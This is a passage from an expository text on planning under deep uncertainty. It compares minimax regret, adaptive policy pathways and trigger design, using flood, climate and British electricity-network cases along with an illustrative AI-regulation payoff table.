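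Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes drew a similar distinction in a 2021 paper on minimax regret in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step planning. Their stage-by-stage method is exact when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. When the uncertainties are linked, they plan over several steps at a time, which gives better solutions but takes more computing. The uncertainties in the AI table are linked because both readings depend on the same hidden fact about the system.

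Nobody can draw the whole decision tree for a policy that lasts decades. Hammond proposes cutting the tree off where the analysis has to stop and attaching a subjective estimate of value at each cut, much as chess programs evaluate positions they cannot play out. A regret-minimiser who does this has to estimate how well both the plan and the benchmark would do beyond each cut.

### How much the benchmark can foresee

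So far, the benchmark has been the best choice for someone who knew everything in advance. Hayashi asks whether an investor should regret holding as soon as the price falls. He may have nothing to regret if he keeps holding and the price recovers, so Hayashi measures regret only at the end of each path, with full hindsight. The alternative is interim regret, where the investor summarises everything after the next price move as a single value and compares his options on that basis.

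This choice can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the investor values his position after the first move by the best result he can guarantee, which is 5 after a rise and −7 after a fall, in both cases by selling. The interim regret is then 7 for holding at the start if the price falls, and 5 for selling if it rises. He therefore sells at once, although this has the largest maximum regret of any plan under full hindsight. If he instead averages over the two later moves, the values are 10 and −6. The regrets become 6 for holding and 10 for selling, so he holds.

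Mehran Poursoltani, Erick Delage and Angelos Georghiou have studied benchmarks between these extremes in work on multistage optimisation. The analyst chooses how many steps ahead the benchmark's decisions can take into account, from no foresight to complete foresight.

In the AI table, an intermediate benchmark could be a decision-maker who knows in advance what the signpost will show, but not whether the system is dangerous. This decision-maker restricts at once if an alarm is coming and otherwise proceeds at once. With 10% error rates, the benchmark's average payoff is −4.6 if the system is dangerous and −0.4 if it is safe. Following the signpost has regrets of 1.9 and 1 against this benchmark, compared with 2.5 and 1.4 against full foresight. The regrets are lower because signal errors also reduce the benchmark's payoff.

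Following the signpost still has the smallest maximum regret, compared with 3.6 for restricting now and 5.4 for proceeding now. The new benchmark lowers regret by 0.6 in the danger state but only 0.4 in the safe state, so it could change a closer decision. It also allows negative regret, because restricting now does better than this benchmark in the danger state. Partial foresight seems fairer for judging officials afterwards, since it excludes errors that nobody could have detected at the time. Regret under full foresight is easier to interpret when planning, because no option can do better than that benchmark.

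### Waste away from the worst case

Minimax regret compares plans only by their largest regret, so it can miss waste in other states. Suppose that, in the AI table with 10% error rates, the government follows the signpost but adds a pointless reporting duty that costs 1 in the safe state and nothing in the danger state. Regret in the safe state rises from 1.4 to 2.4, but the maximum is still the 2.5 in the danger state, so minimax regret ranks the two versions equally.

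The investor can waste even more without raising his maximum regret. His plan's maximum regret of 11 comes from a fall followed by a recovery, so it would still be 11 if he promised to pay a useless fee of 7 after a rise. Once the price had risen, however, keeping the promise would have a maximum regret of 11, compared with 4 for breaking it. The wasteful plan therefore leads to a preference reversal, even if past options are counted. Halpern and Leung's central axiom excludes such plans from the start.

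The simplest fix is to discard any plan if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This rule removes both the reporting duty and the fee, but it cannot settle a tie between two plans when each does better than the other in some state.

A planner can settle many of those ties by comparing the second-largest regrets, then the third-largest, and so on, but the result can depend on how the analyst divides up the states. Suppose one option has regrets of 5, 4 and 0 in three states, and another has 4, 5 and 3. They tie under minimax regret because each has a largest regret of 5. The first wins the tie-break because their second-largest regrets are also equal and its third-largest is smaller. If the analyst splits the first state into two identical ones, the options still tie under minimax regret, but the second wins the tie-break because its second-largest regret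 is 4 and the first's is now 5.

Another way is to use probabilities only to break ties, choosing the tied plan with the smallest expected regret. If every state has a positive probability, waste in any state counts against a plan. The planner can reject the reporting duty without precise probabilities, since any positive probability of the safe state is enough.

In Hayashi's "smooth" model, every state affects the choice from the beginning. The planner raises each regret to a chosen power, multiplies the result by the state's probability and adds up the products. A power of 1 gives expected-value maximisation, and the model approaches minimax regret as the power grows. If the investor squares his regrets and considers the four price paths equally likely, the original plan scores 46.5 and the version with the useless fee scores 85, so he rejects the fee.

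This model also avoids reversals if the investor counts past options and updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, because it then averages a fixed set of penalties. If the investor stops counting the lapsed option after a fall, holding scores 40.5 and selling scores 60.5, and the reversal returns.

The choice of power matters too, because Hayashi's model scores each signal error separately. In the AI table with even odds of danger, the government still follows the signpost at a power of 3. At a power of 4, it restricts at once because the rare miss weighs so heavily.

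## How adaptive-pathways planning sets and revises triggers

Water planners often make staged plans without using regret. They set a standard that a policy has to meet, estimate when the policy will stop meeting it, and prepare a replacement before then. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods into a widely used version of this approach. It takes signposts, triggers and contingency actions from Adaptive Policymaking, and a map of possible sequences of measures from Adaptation Pathways.

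### From an objective to a map

The method has ten steps, which Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate with the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The planners first define success in measurable terms. For the IJsselmeer, they want no floods for the next 100 years, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more than about once every ten years. They then check whether the current policy would meet these targets in a range of futures. By 2100 the sea might rise by 35 to 85 cm, and the population might fall from 16 million to 12 million or grow to 24 million. If the current policy would miss a target in some of these futures, they need further measures.

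The third and fourth steps are to list possible measures and estimate how long each would work. A measure reaches its adaptation tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets the objective. The tipping point is a condition, such as a particular sea level, and its date depends on how fast conditions change. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the measure's "sell-by date" and accept rough estimates of it, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

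*Some freshwater measures for the IJsselmeer, from Haasnoot and colleagues*

| Measure | Estimated sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | after 2100 |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 |

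In the fifth step the planners draw these measures as lines on something like a metro map. A line ends at the measure's tipping point, and transfer stations show which other measures they could switch to. Every complete route meets the minimum standard, although costs and side effects differ. The planners leave out routes that make little sense, such as those that start with the largest measure, which may prove unnecessary and would still be available later.

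Working through the measures also shows which ones rule out others. If the government protects the surrounding land by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it can no longer raise the lake to store extra fresh water.

The sixth step is to pick a few preferred pathways. People who want strong government control of water, people who put nature first and people who trust markets prefer different pathways. But all of them could accept more efficient water use as a first action, so the government can begin before they agree on the rest.

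The planners then add contingency actions, each with a signpost and a trigger. Corrective actions adjust the plan, defensive actions protect it without changing it, and capitalising actions take advantage of favourable developments. In the eighth step, the planners combine these elements into a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait. A large rise in the level of the IJsselmeer can wait until about 2080, but planning rules may be needed much sooner to prevent building that would make it impossible. In the last two steps, the government carries out the first actions and monitors the signposts. If the plan's assumptions clearly no longer hold, it reassesses the whole plan.

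### Setting the trigger

A replacement has to be working by the time the old measure fails. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, therefore count back from the tipping point by the lead time to find the last moment for a decision. The lead time covers study, preparation and construction, and is shorter when a new measure can build on an old one. Adding a margin for error gives

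trigger date = tipping-point date − lead time − safety margin

In an invented example, a town's flood wall meets its safety standard until the sea has risen by 50 cm. The replacement is a storm barrier with a lead time of 20 years, and the town wants a safety margin of 5 years. The sea may rise by 5 mm or 10 mm a year.

*Illustration: trigger dates for a flood wall*

| | Slow rise (5 mm a year) | Fast rise (10 mm a year) |
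|---|---|---|
| Wall reaches its tipping point | year 100 | year 50 |
| Trigger date for the barrier | year 75 | year 25 |
| Rise in sea level at that date | 37.5 cm | 25 cm |
| Date when a 25 cm trigger fires | year 50 | year 25 |

A town that watches only the height of the sea has to set its trigger at 25 cm to be safe in the fast case. If the rise is slow, that trigger fires in year 50, which is 25 years too early. The town can avoid this by also watching the rate and starting work when the remaining margin equals 25 years of rise at the current rate. But a rate is harder to measure than a height, so this signpost is noisier.

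Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) distinguish signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track performance, such as flood damage. Outside conditions usually give earlier and clearer signals. Damage depends on many things, but officials may find it more convincing because it bears directly on their objectives. Haasnoot and colleagues also separate weak signals, which justify preparation, from strong ones, which indicate that a tipping point is likely.

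### When an option closes

A tipping point depends on the objective and on outside conditions, so losing another option does not move it. This removes the cause of the reversal in the moratorium example, where fast deployment looked better once the moratorium had lapsed. If the government had instead required a payoff of at least 2 in both states, staged controls would have met that standard. Fast deployment would have failed it in the dangerous state, and the moratorium would have failed it in the safe one. When the moratorium lapsed a year later, staged controls would still pass and fast deployment would still fail, so the government would keep to its plan.

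This works only if the standard is strict enough to decide between the policies. All three would meet a standard of −1, so the government would need another way to choose. Haasnoot and colleagues compare pathways on a scorecard of costs and side effects, and suggest cost–benefit or multi-criteria analysis as a further step. A government that ranked the pathways that met the standard by maximum regret, as some climate and flood studies do, would still reverse its choice when the moratorium lapsed, even if a pathways map had shown the lapse in advance.

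Losing an option can also move a trigger, because the lead time depends on which measure comes next. If the town could raise its wall in 3 years, it could wait until year 42 in the fast case. If houses built against the wall prevent this and only the barrier remains, the town has to decide by year 25. Losing the option makes the town act sooner, whereas the regret-minimising government relaxed its policy when it lost its strictest option.

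Fixing triggers in advance also simplifies the later decision, because the town has to check whether the sea has reached a certain level rather than recalculate the merits of every option. But the method does not compel the town to act. Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) note that decision-makers can put off the next measure if they accept missing the objective until the measure is in place.

### When planners change the standard

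The date of a tipping point can be very sensitive to the target, and relaxing the target can postpone it by decades even if physical conditions stay the same. In the IJsselmeer example, the first estimates were that the current plan would last about 30 years. Newer model results indicated that the pathways would keep shortages to about once in 100 years, which is much stricter than the target. If shortages once in ten years were acceptable, the current plan might last about 50 years.

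This makes preference reversals possible again. A government that reaches a trigger and no longer wants to pay for the next measure can loosen the target, and its map will then show that no measure is due. Some revisions are justified, because new research may show that the sea is rising faster than assumed, or the public may become less willing to live with floods. These cases differ from a reversal because something has changed that the original plan left out or treated as grounds for revision. The same distinction would apply if an AI developer raised a capability threshold that its next model was about to cross.

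Haasnoot and colleagues do not discuss dynamic inconsistency in their 2013 paper, but they come closest when they treat changing preferences as one more uncertainty. They propose monitoring how much flood and drought risk society accepts, along with sea level and land use. This is sensible if values drift slowly and independently of the trigger, but it does not help if the planner's preferences change because the trigger has arrived. They also observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to say when a measure has failed. Vague targets also make reversals hard to detect, since almost any decision will fit them.

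The Dutch Delta Programme, which is responsible for long-term flood protection and freshwater supply, included the IJsselmeer example in its guide to adaptive planning. Later evidence suggested that the sea might rise faster and further than the programme's scenarios assumed. Haasnoot and colleagues reported in 2018 that the programme investigated the possible consequences and commissioned more research, but did not bring forward or change any of its planned measures. Planners using the method are supposed to respond this way to a weak signal, but a government reluctant to spend money would do the same. An outsider could tell which was happening only if the programme had stated beforehand how much acceleration would justify moving a decision date, and Haasnoot and colleagues say that such signal values can change as new information comes in.

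### Triggers that fire late or needlessly

In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) tested two signposts on real data from the Niger River. They imagined that the city of Niamey had adopted an adaptive plan in 1985. The city's levees could hold back a flow of 2,000 cubic metres per second, and the city accepted a flood once every 25 years. If floods became more frequent, it would raise the levees to withstand 2,700 cubic metres per second.

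One signpost was the average of the yearly peak flows over the previous 15 years, and the other was the highest flow of the previous 25. The average began to rise in 1997 and passed the top of its range of possible triggers in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below its range until 2010 and also gave a confident signal in 2012. So the city would have waited 27 years for clear evidence, and any lead time for building levees would have added to the wait.

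The test cannot show exactly how late the signal was, because nobody knows in which year the true flood risk crossed the limit. Some delay is unavoidable because both signposts use data from many past years. A shorter period would react faster but would also respond to chance runs of wet years. Raso and colleagues describe a related trade-off between relevance (how closely a signpost follows what matters) and observability (how accurately planners can measure it). The 25-year maximum is more relevant because it reflects changes in both the typical flood and the spread of floods, while the 15-year average is easier to measure but largely misses changes in the spread.

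Another test concerns the Afsluitdijk, the 32 km dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) considers a decision the Dutch government might make around 2050. The government would strengthen the renovated dam if the yearly chance of failure had risen above 1 in 5,000. If the chance had fallen below 1 in 12,000, it could make the dam smaller and use the space for nature and recreation.

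The rate of sea-level rise was a good signpost only if nothing else changed. It could not detect stronger storm surges, which would also endanger the dam. A signpost based on each year's highest water level detected both dangers, and the trigger with the lowest expected cost lay between 2.3 and 2.6 m. But this signpost could not reliably tell when the dam had become safe enough to reduce, probably because a risk of 1 in 12,000 differs so little from the 1 in 10,000 that the law requires. Adding data from four neighbouring measuring stations made it more reliable, though a noticeable chance of error remained. Where no trigger keeps both kinds of error low, Raso and colleagues conclude that planners may do better with a fixed design that copes with many futures.

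To choose the trigger, they weight the loss from each kind of error by its probability, as in the AI table, and add the results. This gives the same answer as treating the two states as equally likely. In one illustration, needless action costs $1 million and a missed adaptation costs $2 million. A minimax-regret planner with those losses would set the trigger where the two weighted losses are equal, so false alarms would be twice as probable as misses.

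Planners who most want to avoid acting too late can reduce that risk by accepting more false alarms. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, examined coastal flooding in New Zealand. They counted how many floods reached a given height within a monitoring period and calculated the probability of acting too soon or too late. They concluded that planners can be confident of triggering a change, such as moving a community, before flooding passes the agreed threshold, but that it will be hard to avoid sometimes triggering it too early. They expected early signals to appear in ten-year monitoring periods starting in 2021, which left little time to agree on the triggers.

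Moving too early is a serious loss for a community, so residents have reason to dispute a signal that may be false. Stephens and colleagues recommend adding social, economic, cultural and political signals to the physical ones. All three studies examine whether a planner could recognise the moment to act. Better measurement doesn't settle the separate question of whether the planner would still want to act then.

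### Optimising the whole rule

Analysts can have a computer search for good triggers instead of setting each one by judgement. In direct policy search, they write a decision rule with a few adjustable numbers, simulate it across many possible futures, and change the numbers until the results stop improving. Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues apply the technique to reservoirs, where the usual method of planning backwards from the last stage becomes impractical for large systems with several objectives.

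*Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies* (2017) applies the approach to dikes, using a rule with two adjustable numbers, a "buffer" and a "freeboard". When the gap between the water level and the top of the dike falls below the buffer, the planner raises the dike enough to restore the buffer, plus the extra height of the freeboard. With invented values of 1 m for the buffer and 0.5 m for the freeboard, if the gap fell to 0.9 m, the planner would raise the dike by 0.6 m. A larger freeboard costs more each time but saves the planner from building again the next year.

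The alternative is a schedule that fixes every heightening in advance. The planner then builds too much if water levels rise more slowly than the schedule assumes, and the result can be catastrophic if they rise faster. A rule avoids both problems because the planner's actions depend on the actual water level.

The computer scores each rule over the whole period, so it looks for the rule a planner would choose if they could commit to it from the start. It does not check whether the planner will want to keep following that rule later. In the town with the flood wall, the best trigger that uses height alone is 25 cm if the barrier must never be late. But if the sea has risen by only 12.5 cm in year 25, the town knows that the rise is slow. If it repeated the search then, it would get 37.5 cm and drop its original trigger. The original rule made no allowance for the rate of rise, even though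 the town could have expected to learn it.

Wang and Johnson (2024), in *Incorporating learning into direct policy search for flood risk management*, build this learning into the plan. The standard method searches for the rule with the best average result over all the simulated futures. Wang and Johnson repeat the search with different weights on the futures to produce rules suited to different conditions. They then search for a "metapolicy" that specifies how to switch between these rules as evidence changes the estimated likelihood of each future. The plan includes these switches from the start, so they are not preference reversals.

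In their simulations of dike heightening, the metapolicies reduced flood damage by an average of 35.1% compared with standard rules of similar cost. The improvement was largest when the sea rose least. Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Direct Policy Search for Adaptive Management of Flood Risk*, reports the same pattern using hypervolume, a measure of the overall quality of a set of trade-offs between cost and damage. Hypervolume improved by 90% in futures with low water levels, 46% with medium levels and 35% with high levels. Learning thus seems to help most when water levels turn out to be low, perhaps because the planner can then stop preparing for severe flooding.

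To achieve these gains, the planner needs initial probabilities for the futures and a way of updating them, and a minimax-regret planner has neither. The simulations also used a simplified model in which every section of the dike has the same height.

### A recent application in Shanghai

Hu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Robust adaptive pathways for long-term flood control in delta cities*, combine pathways with Robust Decision Making. They started with a storm that dropped 140.7 mm of rain on Shanghai in three hours in September 2013, and simulated 100 versions of it with heavier rainfall and drains that had lost up to half their capacity. They tested better drains, more green space, and deep tunnels that could absorb 30%, 50% or 70% of the runoff. Following the city's flood plan, they set a target of reducing risk by an average of 70%.

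Loss of drainage capacity mattered most. Better drains alone stop meeting the target when capacity has fallen by 7%. Adding green space raises that limit to 11%, and adding the smallest tunnel raises it to 48%. Hu and colleagues recommend starting with drains and green space, then building the smallest tunnel, and enlarging it later if necessary.

The small gap between the first two tipping points limits how long the city can wait. If drainage capacity fell by one percentage point a year, drains and green space would together last 11 years. If the tunnel took ten years to plan and build, the city would have to decide on it within one year, even with no margin for delays. By then it would have learned very little about which future was arriving.

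The ranking of the pathways is less secure than the tipping points. The two larger tunnels score best on risk reduction and value for money. The three-measure pathway becomes the most promising option when Hu and colleagues also score how long each option lasts and how flexible it is, weighting all four criteria equally. They measure flexibility by counting the measures in a plan, so this pathway scores three and a single large tunnel scores one. But a tunnel can also be expanded in stages from 30% to 50% to 70%, and counting those stages separately could give it a score of three as well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the largest tunnel might rank first if flexibility were defined differently or given less weight.

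They describe part of their evaluation as regret-based, but they compare each option with the city's existing defences rather than with the best option available in each future. Unlike regret, their measure therefore doesn't depend on which other options are available.

### Whether "good enough" is a sound standard

Pathways planners, like users of Robust Decision Making, are robust satisficers. Mogensen and Thorstad find that the developers of Robust Decision Making usually define a good-enough strategy as one with small regret, and let each decision-maker choose how small. Under that definition, whether a strategy is good enough can depend on which other strategies are available.

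Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each set of probabilities that fits the evidence counts as one voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, so taxes alone win with 40% against 30% for each version. Approval voting, where voters support every option they find acceptable, can prevent this, but it does so reliably only if "acceptable" means the same thing whatever else is on the ballot. They therefore favour a fixed threshold over one based on regret.

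Mogensen and Thorstad see a further reason against using regret when the danger is a global catastrophe. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were going to make the Earth uninhabitable, every option would have zero regret, even though the outcome would be catastrophic. The developers of Robust Decision Making defend regret because officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that this has some value, but they care more about keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice, since analysts can divide one policy into as many variants as they like.

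One objection is that a satisficer may choose a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the planner can treat the standard as a minimum requirement and then discard any option that another beats in every future. This leaves open how to choose among the remaining options, and if the planner uses regret, the choice again depends on which options are available.

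Planners find it harder to avoid probabilities. A planner who says that a policy succeeds in most futures has to count futures, and the count depends on how the analyst generated them. One early study that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss used 1,611 combinations of uncertain quantities. Treating each combination equally looks much like assigning them equal probabilities, which the method's users wanted to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a defence for planners who count sets of probabilities instead of futures. Such sets need not be competing guesses of which exactly one is correct, so a measure of how many sets a policy is acceptable under need not be a probability. They doubt that this defence works for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

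The hidden probabilities do help a planner avoid reversals in a staged plan. Choosing the plan that succeeds in the most futures is in effect maximising expected value, with a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the planner drops futures as evidence rules them out and keeps the same weights on the others, the plan with the highest count at the start still has the highest count later, as it would for an expected-value planner.

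Counting the sets of probabilities under which a plan is acceptable does not give the same protection, even with a fixed threshold. Suppose the government that had two research teams' models of a signpost and could not act until next year accepts any expected payoff of −6 or better. Before the signpost reading, "proceed whatever it shows" has expected payoffs of −3.6 and −2.9, so it is acceptable under both models and no plan can be acceptable under more. After an alarm, proceeding has an expected payoff of −10 under the first model and −4 under the second, while restricting has −5.9 and −5.3. Restricting is now acceptable under both models and proceeding only under the second, so a government that had settled on proceeding would change its mind.

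Mogensen and Thorstad also leave open whether approval voting is the best model, because other voting methods may protect just as well against split votes without needing a threshold. Experience cannot settle the matter yet, because the tools are new and the policies they inform will play out over decades. For now, the case for "good enough" depends on whether its principles seem reasonable.

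## Regret in staged climate, flood and electricity planning

Analysts have compared staged strategies by regret since at least the 1990s, first in climate policy and later in flood protection. They usually score a whole plan in advance. Great Britain's electricity planners instead repeat the calculation every year, and their recommendations can change for several reasons.

### Climate policies with midcourse corrections

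In their 1996 paper *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*, Robert Lempert and Steven Bankes of RAND and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger compared three policies for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions. Two were fixed policies based on different forecasts. "Do-a-Little" suits a world where climate change does limited harm, and "Emissions-Stabilization" suits one where it does a lot. Under the third, the planner watches the climate and the economy and adjusts the policy in response.

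The researchers tested the policies on linked climate and economic models, in futures that included abrupt climate change and breakthroughs that made emissions much cheaper to cut. Each fixed policy did well where its forecast was right but could fail severely where it was wrong. The researchers were not surprised that the adaptive policy avoided large errors.

Lempert and Bankes returned to the subject with Steven Popper in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They measured a strategy's regret in each simulated future against the best of the strategies they considered. Fixed policies had large regrets in some futures. A strategy that committed the government to an emissions milestone did too, because the milestone sometimes proved too expensive. Adding a "safety valve", which lets the government relax the milestone if costs climb too high, made the strategy perform well in a wider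 range of futures.

A government that used the safety valve would be carrying out its plan, not reversing it. In both studies, however, a computer made the corrections by following a rule. The researchers did not test whether planners who recalculated their regret partway through would still want to make those corrections.

### Raising a dike after the news

Flood planners have applied minimax regret to decisions made in stages. In *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change*, van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues (2017) use a conceptual model to choose dike height and floodplain development. A conventional analysis chooses these investments without allowing for new information about the climate, while their adaptive analysis lets the planner change them after such information arrives. The analyst also lists several learning scenarios for how knowledge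 of sea-level rise or peak river flows might develop.

An invented example shows why the chance to invest again later can change today's choice. An authority can build a low dike for 4 or a high one for 10. The low dike is enough if the sea rises a little, but if it rises a lot, flood damage with the low dike totals 15, of which 1 comes before year 20 and 4 before year 40. Raising the low dike costs 7 and prevents all later damage.

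*Illustration: total cost of five dike plans*

| | Small rise | Large rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build high now | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Build low and never raise it | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Build low, raise it if news in year 20 shows a large rise | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Build low, raise it if news in year 40 shows a large rise | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Build low, raise it in year 40 without any news | 11 | 15 | 7 |
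| Benchmark (lowest cost) | 4 | 10 | |

A conventional analysis compares only the first two rows and favours the high dike. If the authority is sure of clear news by year 40, it should build the low dike, because its maximum regret is then at most 5. If the news might never come, the low dike's maximum regret rises to at least 7, and the high dike is best again. The choice therefore depends as much on the learning scenarios as on the sea-level scenarios, and leaving out the case of no news would make the low dike look better than it is.

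van der Pol and colleagues also find that the prospect of changing investments later affects today's best choice, and their results suggest that adaptive solutions are more robust than conventional ones. This is partly to be expected, since adding plans that never beat the benchmark cannot raise the smallest maximum regret.

The advantage depends on what the authority does later. In the invented example, if clear news of a large rise arrives, the authority has no reason to abandon the plan, because raising the dike costs 7 and prevents more damage than that. But suppose the authority has built the low dike and intends to raise it in year 40 if no news has come. At the start, this plan had a maximum regret of 7, against 9 for never raising the dike. By year 40, building the high dike at the start is no longer an option. If the authority recalculates regret using only the options still open,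 raising the dike has a regret of 7 if the rise is small, while leaving it alone has a regret of 4 if the rise is large. It therefore leaves the dike alone, contrary to its plan.

Planning over several periods does not always involve learning. *Minimizing Urban Floodplain Management Regrets under Deeply Uncertain Climate Change* (2019) describes a model for scheduling flood measures over several periods, in combinations meant to limit the regret of building too little or too much. In a stylised example where the community tolerates mild damage, smaller floodwalls combined with floodproofed basements and moderately raised mobile homes can be more robust than larger floodwalls alone.

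### Yearly decisions on Britain's electricity network

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) plans Great Britain's electricity transmission network, a job National Grid used to do. When a line is too small for the power that generators want to send through it, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. A new line reduces these congestion costs, but planners have to start work years before they know how much power it will carry.

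National Grid made these decisions through a yearly process called the Network Options Assessment. NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review* explains the method, which is called "single year least worst regret", and was written after the energy regulator Ofgem requested further analysis in September 2016. Least worst regret is the industry's name for minimax regret. The planners find the best set of upgrades for each of several energy scenarios, then use regret to decide which projects should proceed in the coming year and which should wait. They repeat this the next year and can cancel a project they no longer need.

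The method was still in use in March 2025, with some changes to the categories. NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) gives a worked example with two upgrades and three scenarios. For each upgrade, planners can either proceed in time to meet the earliest possible date or hold back, which usually delays the upgrade by a year in the example.

*NESO's worked example, in £ million, with a recalculation that leaves out scenario A*

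| Advice for the coming year | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cost in C | Worst regret | Worst regret without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead with 1, hold back 2 | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 | 35 |
| Hold back 1, press ahead with 2 | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 | 5 |
| Press ahead with both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 | 33 |
| Hold back both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 15 | 15 |

NESO's planners would hold back both upgrades, with a worst regret of £15 million. The costs in the table assume that later decisions will suit whichever scenario occurs. In scenario C, for example, the planners cancel the second upgrade, even if they pressed ahead with it in the first year. The calculation therefore assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after one year. When the planners are still uncertain a year later, they make the same assumption again.

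### Starting projects and then stalling

This assumption can lead planners to start a project and then delay it. In the review, NESO says the method can be "proactive" early in a project, when the next year's spending is low, and "reticent" later, when construction raises it.

Suppose an upgrade costs £2 million to design in the first year and £40 million to build in the second. If demand for the line turns out to be high, each year of delay adds £10 million in congestion costs. If demand turns out to be low, the upgrade is worthless. In the first year, proceeding risks a regret of £2 million and waiting risks £10 million, so the planners pay for the design. A year later they have learned nothing more about demand, but building risks a regret of £40 million and waiting still risks £10 million, so they wait.

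If nothing changes, the planners will wait every year. After five years of delay, congestion costs in the high-demand case will have reached £50 million, whereas designing and building the line at once would have risked only £42 million in the low-demand case. Each yearly decision minimised the regret the planners calculated, but they left out the possibility that they still would not know the level of demand a year later.

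An expected-cost planner who gave the two cases even odds and assumed the answer would arrive within a year would make the same choices, so minimax regret is not the cause of this problem. NESO likewise says the tendency does not depend on the decision rule. It considers the method useful for keeping competing projects alive until planners can examine them more closely, although planners may then develop two projects that serve the same purpose.

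### New forecasts and changed menus

A recommendation can also switch because the scenarios have changed. In NESO's worked example, the planners hold back the second upgrade because of scenario A. If they dropped A, perhaps after a change in government policy, they would proceed with the upgrade, with a worst regret of £5 million. This would be reasonable if A had become impossible, but harder to defend if A had only become unlikely, because minimax regret gives a scenario either full influence or none.

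The menu of options can cause a switch even without new information. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with three projects whose costs are added together. A negative cost means that a project saves money.

*Anderson and Zachary's three projects*

| | Cost in A | Cost in B | Cost in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
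| Project Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Project Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

When X, Y and Z are all available, minimax regret selects Y alone, with a maximum regret of 2. If Z is unavailable, it selects both X and Y, with a maximum regret of 1. Z's availability changes the decision about X even though the planners never choose Z.

The difference comes from scenario C. With Z available, the best result there is a saving of 4, from doing Y and Z. Doing X and Y saves only 1, a regret of 3, so the planners leave X out. Without Z, the best result in C is a saving of 2, and the regret of doing X and Y falls to 1. Y alone still has a regret of 2 in scenario A, so the planners now add X.

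Anderson and Zachary assume a single decision, but the same thing could happen between two yearly assessments. If a company withdrew Z after the first year, X would change from "wait" to "proceed" even though forecasts and costs had stayed the same. This resembles the lapsed moratorium in the AI example, except that someone other than the planner removes the option.

Both the scenarios and the proposed projects can change from one year to the next, so a change in the published advice doesn't show which of them caused it. The operator could find out by running the new scenarios on the old list of projects, and then the old scenarios on the new list. It would also have to hold constant the money already spent, because that spending alone can change the advice on a project as it moves from design to construction.

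Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could exploit the way minimax regret depends on the menu of options. They show that any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable rival. In NESO's example, pressing ahead with both upgrades has the highest worst regret of the four choices. If someone adds an option that costs £300 million in scenarios A and B but saves £30 million in C, pressing ahead with both has the lowest worst regret, at £165 million. NESO's review advises planners to include only options they could really deliver, which would exclude invented rivals but not a genuine project that the planners never choose.

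Regret-based recommendations can also depend on whether planners assess projects separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each with a regret of 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in the other if it does not. Both go ahead if planners assess them separately. But the maximum combined regret is 8 for neither, 6 for both and 4 for only one, so only one goes ahead if planners assess them together. NESO's 2025 methodology allows planners to assess regions separately when there are many options, so whether they recommend an upgrade could depend on where they draw the regional boundaries, even if upgrades in different regions do not affect each other's costs. The boundaries would not matter in that case if planners minimised expected cost instead.

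### When two scenarios decide

Ofgem was already worried in 2016 that the most demanding of National Grid's scenarios, "Gone Green", would lead the company to build lines too early or build lines that nobody needed. NESO accepts in the review that the scenarios with the greatest and least need for new lines largely determine the result. The demanding scenario may have more influence because congestion costs can keep growing, while the regret from an unnecessary line cannot exceed what the line cost.

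NESO kept the method but added two checks. A committee, with Ofgem observing, would examine recommendations that were not clear-cut. The planners would also calculate how likely each scenario would have to be to justify an investment. In NESO's worked example, this probability check supports holding back both upgrades. Proceeding with the second upgrade has a lower expected cost only if the probability of scenario A is below about 16%.

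Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, explains why extreme scenarios have so much influence. He studies choices along a single scale, such as how much generating capacity to buy, where the cost curve in every scenario is convex (it bends upwards). At the minimax-regret amount, buying more would usually increase regret in one scenario and buying less would increase it in another. Those two scenarios determine the amount, and the others have no effect unless one becomes more extreme.

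For generating capacity, Zachary approximates the cost of buying an amount x in scenario i as

cost = bᵢe^(−λx) + cx

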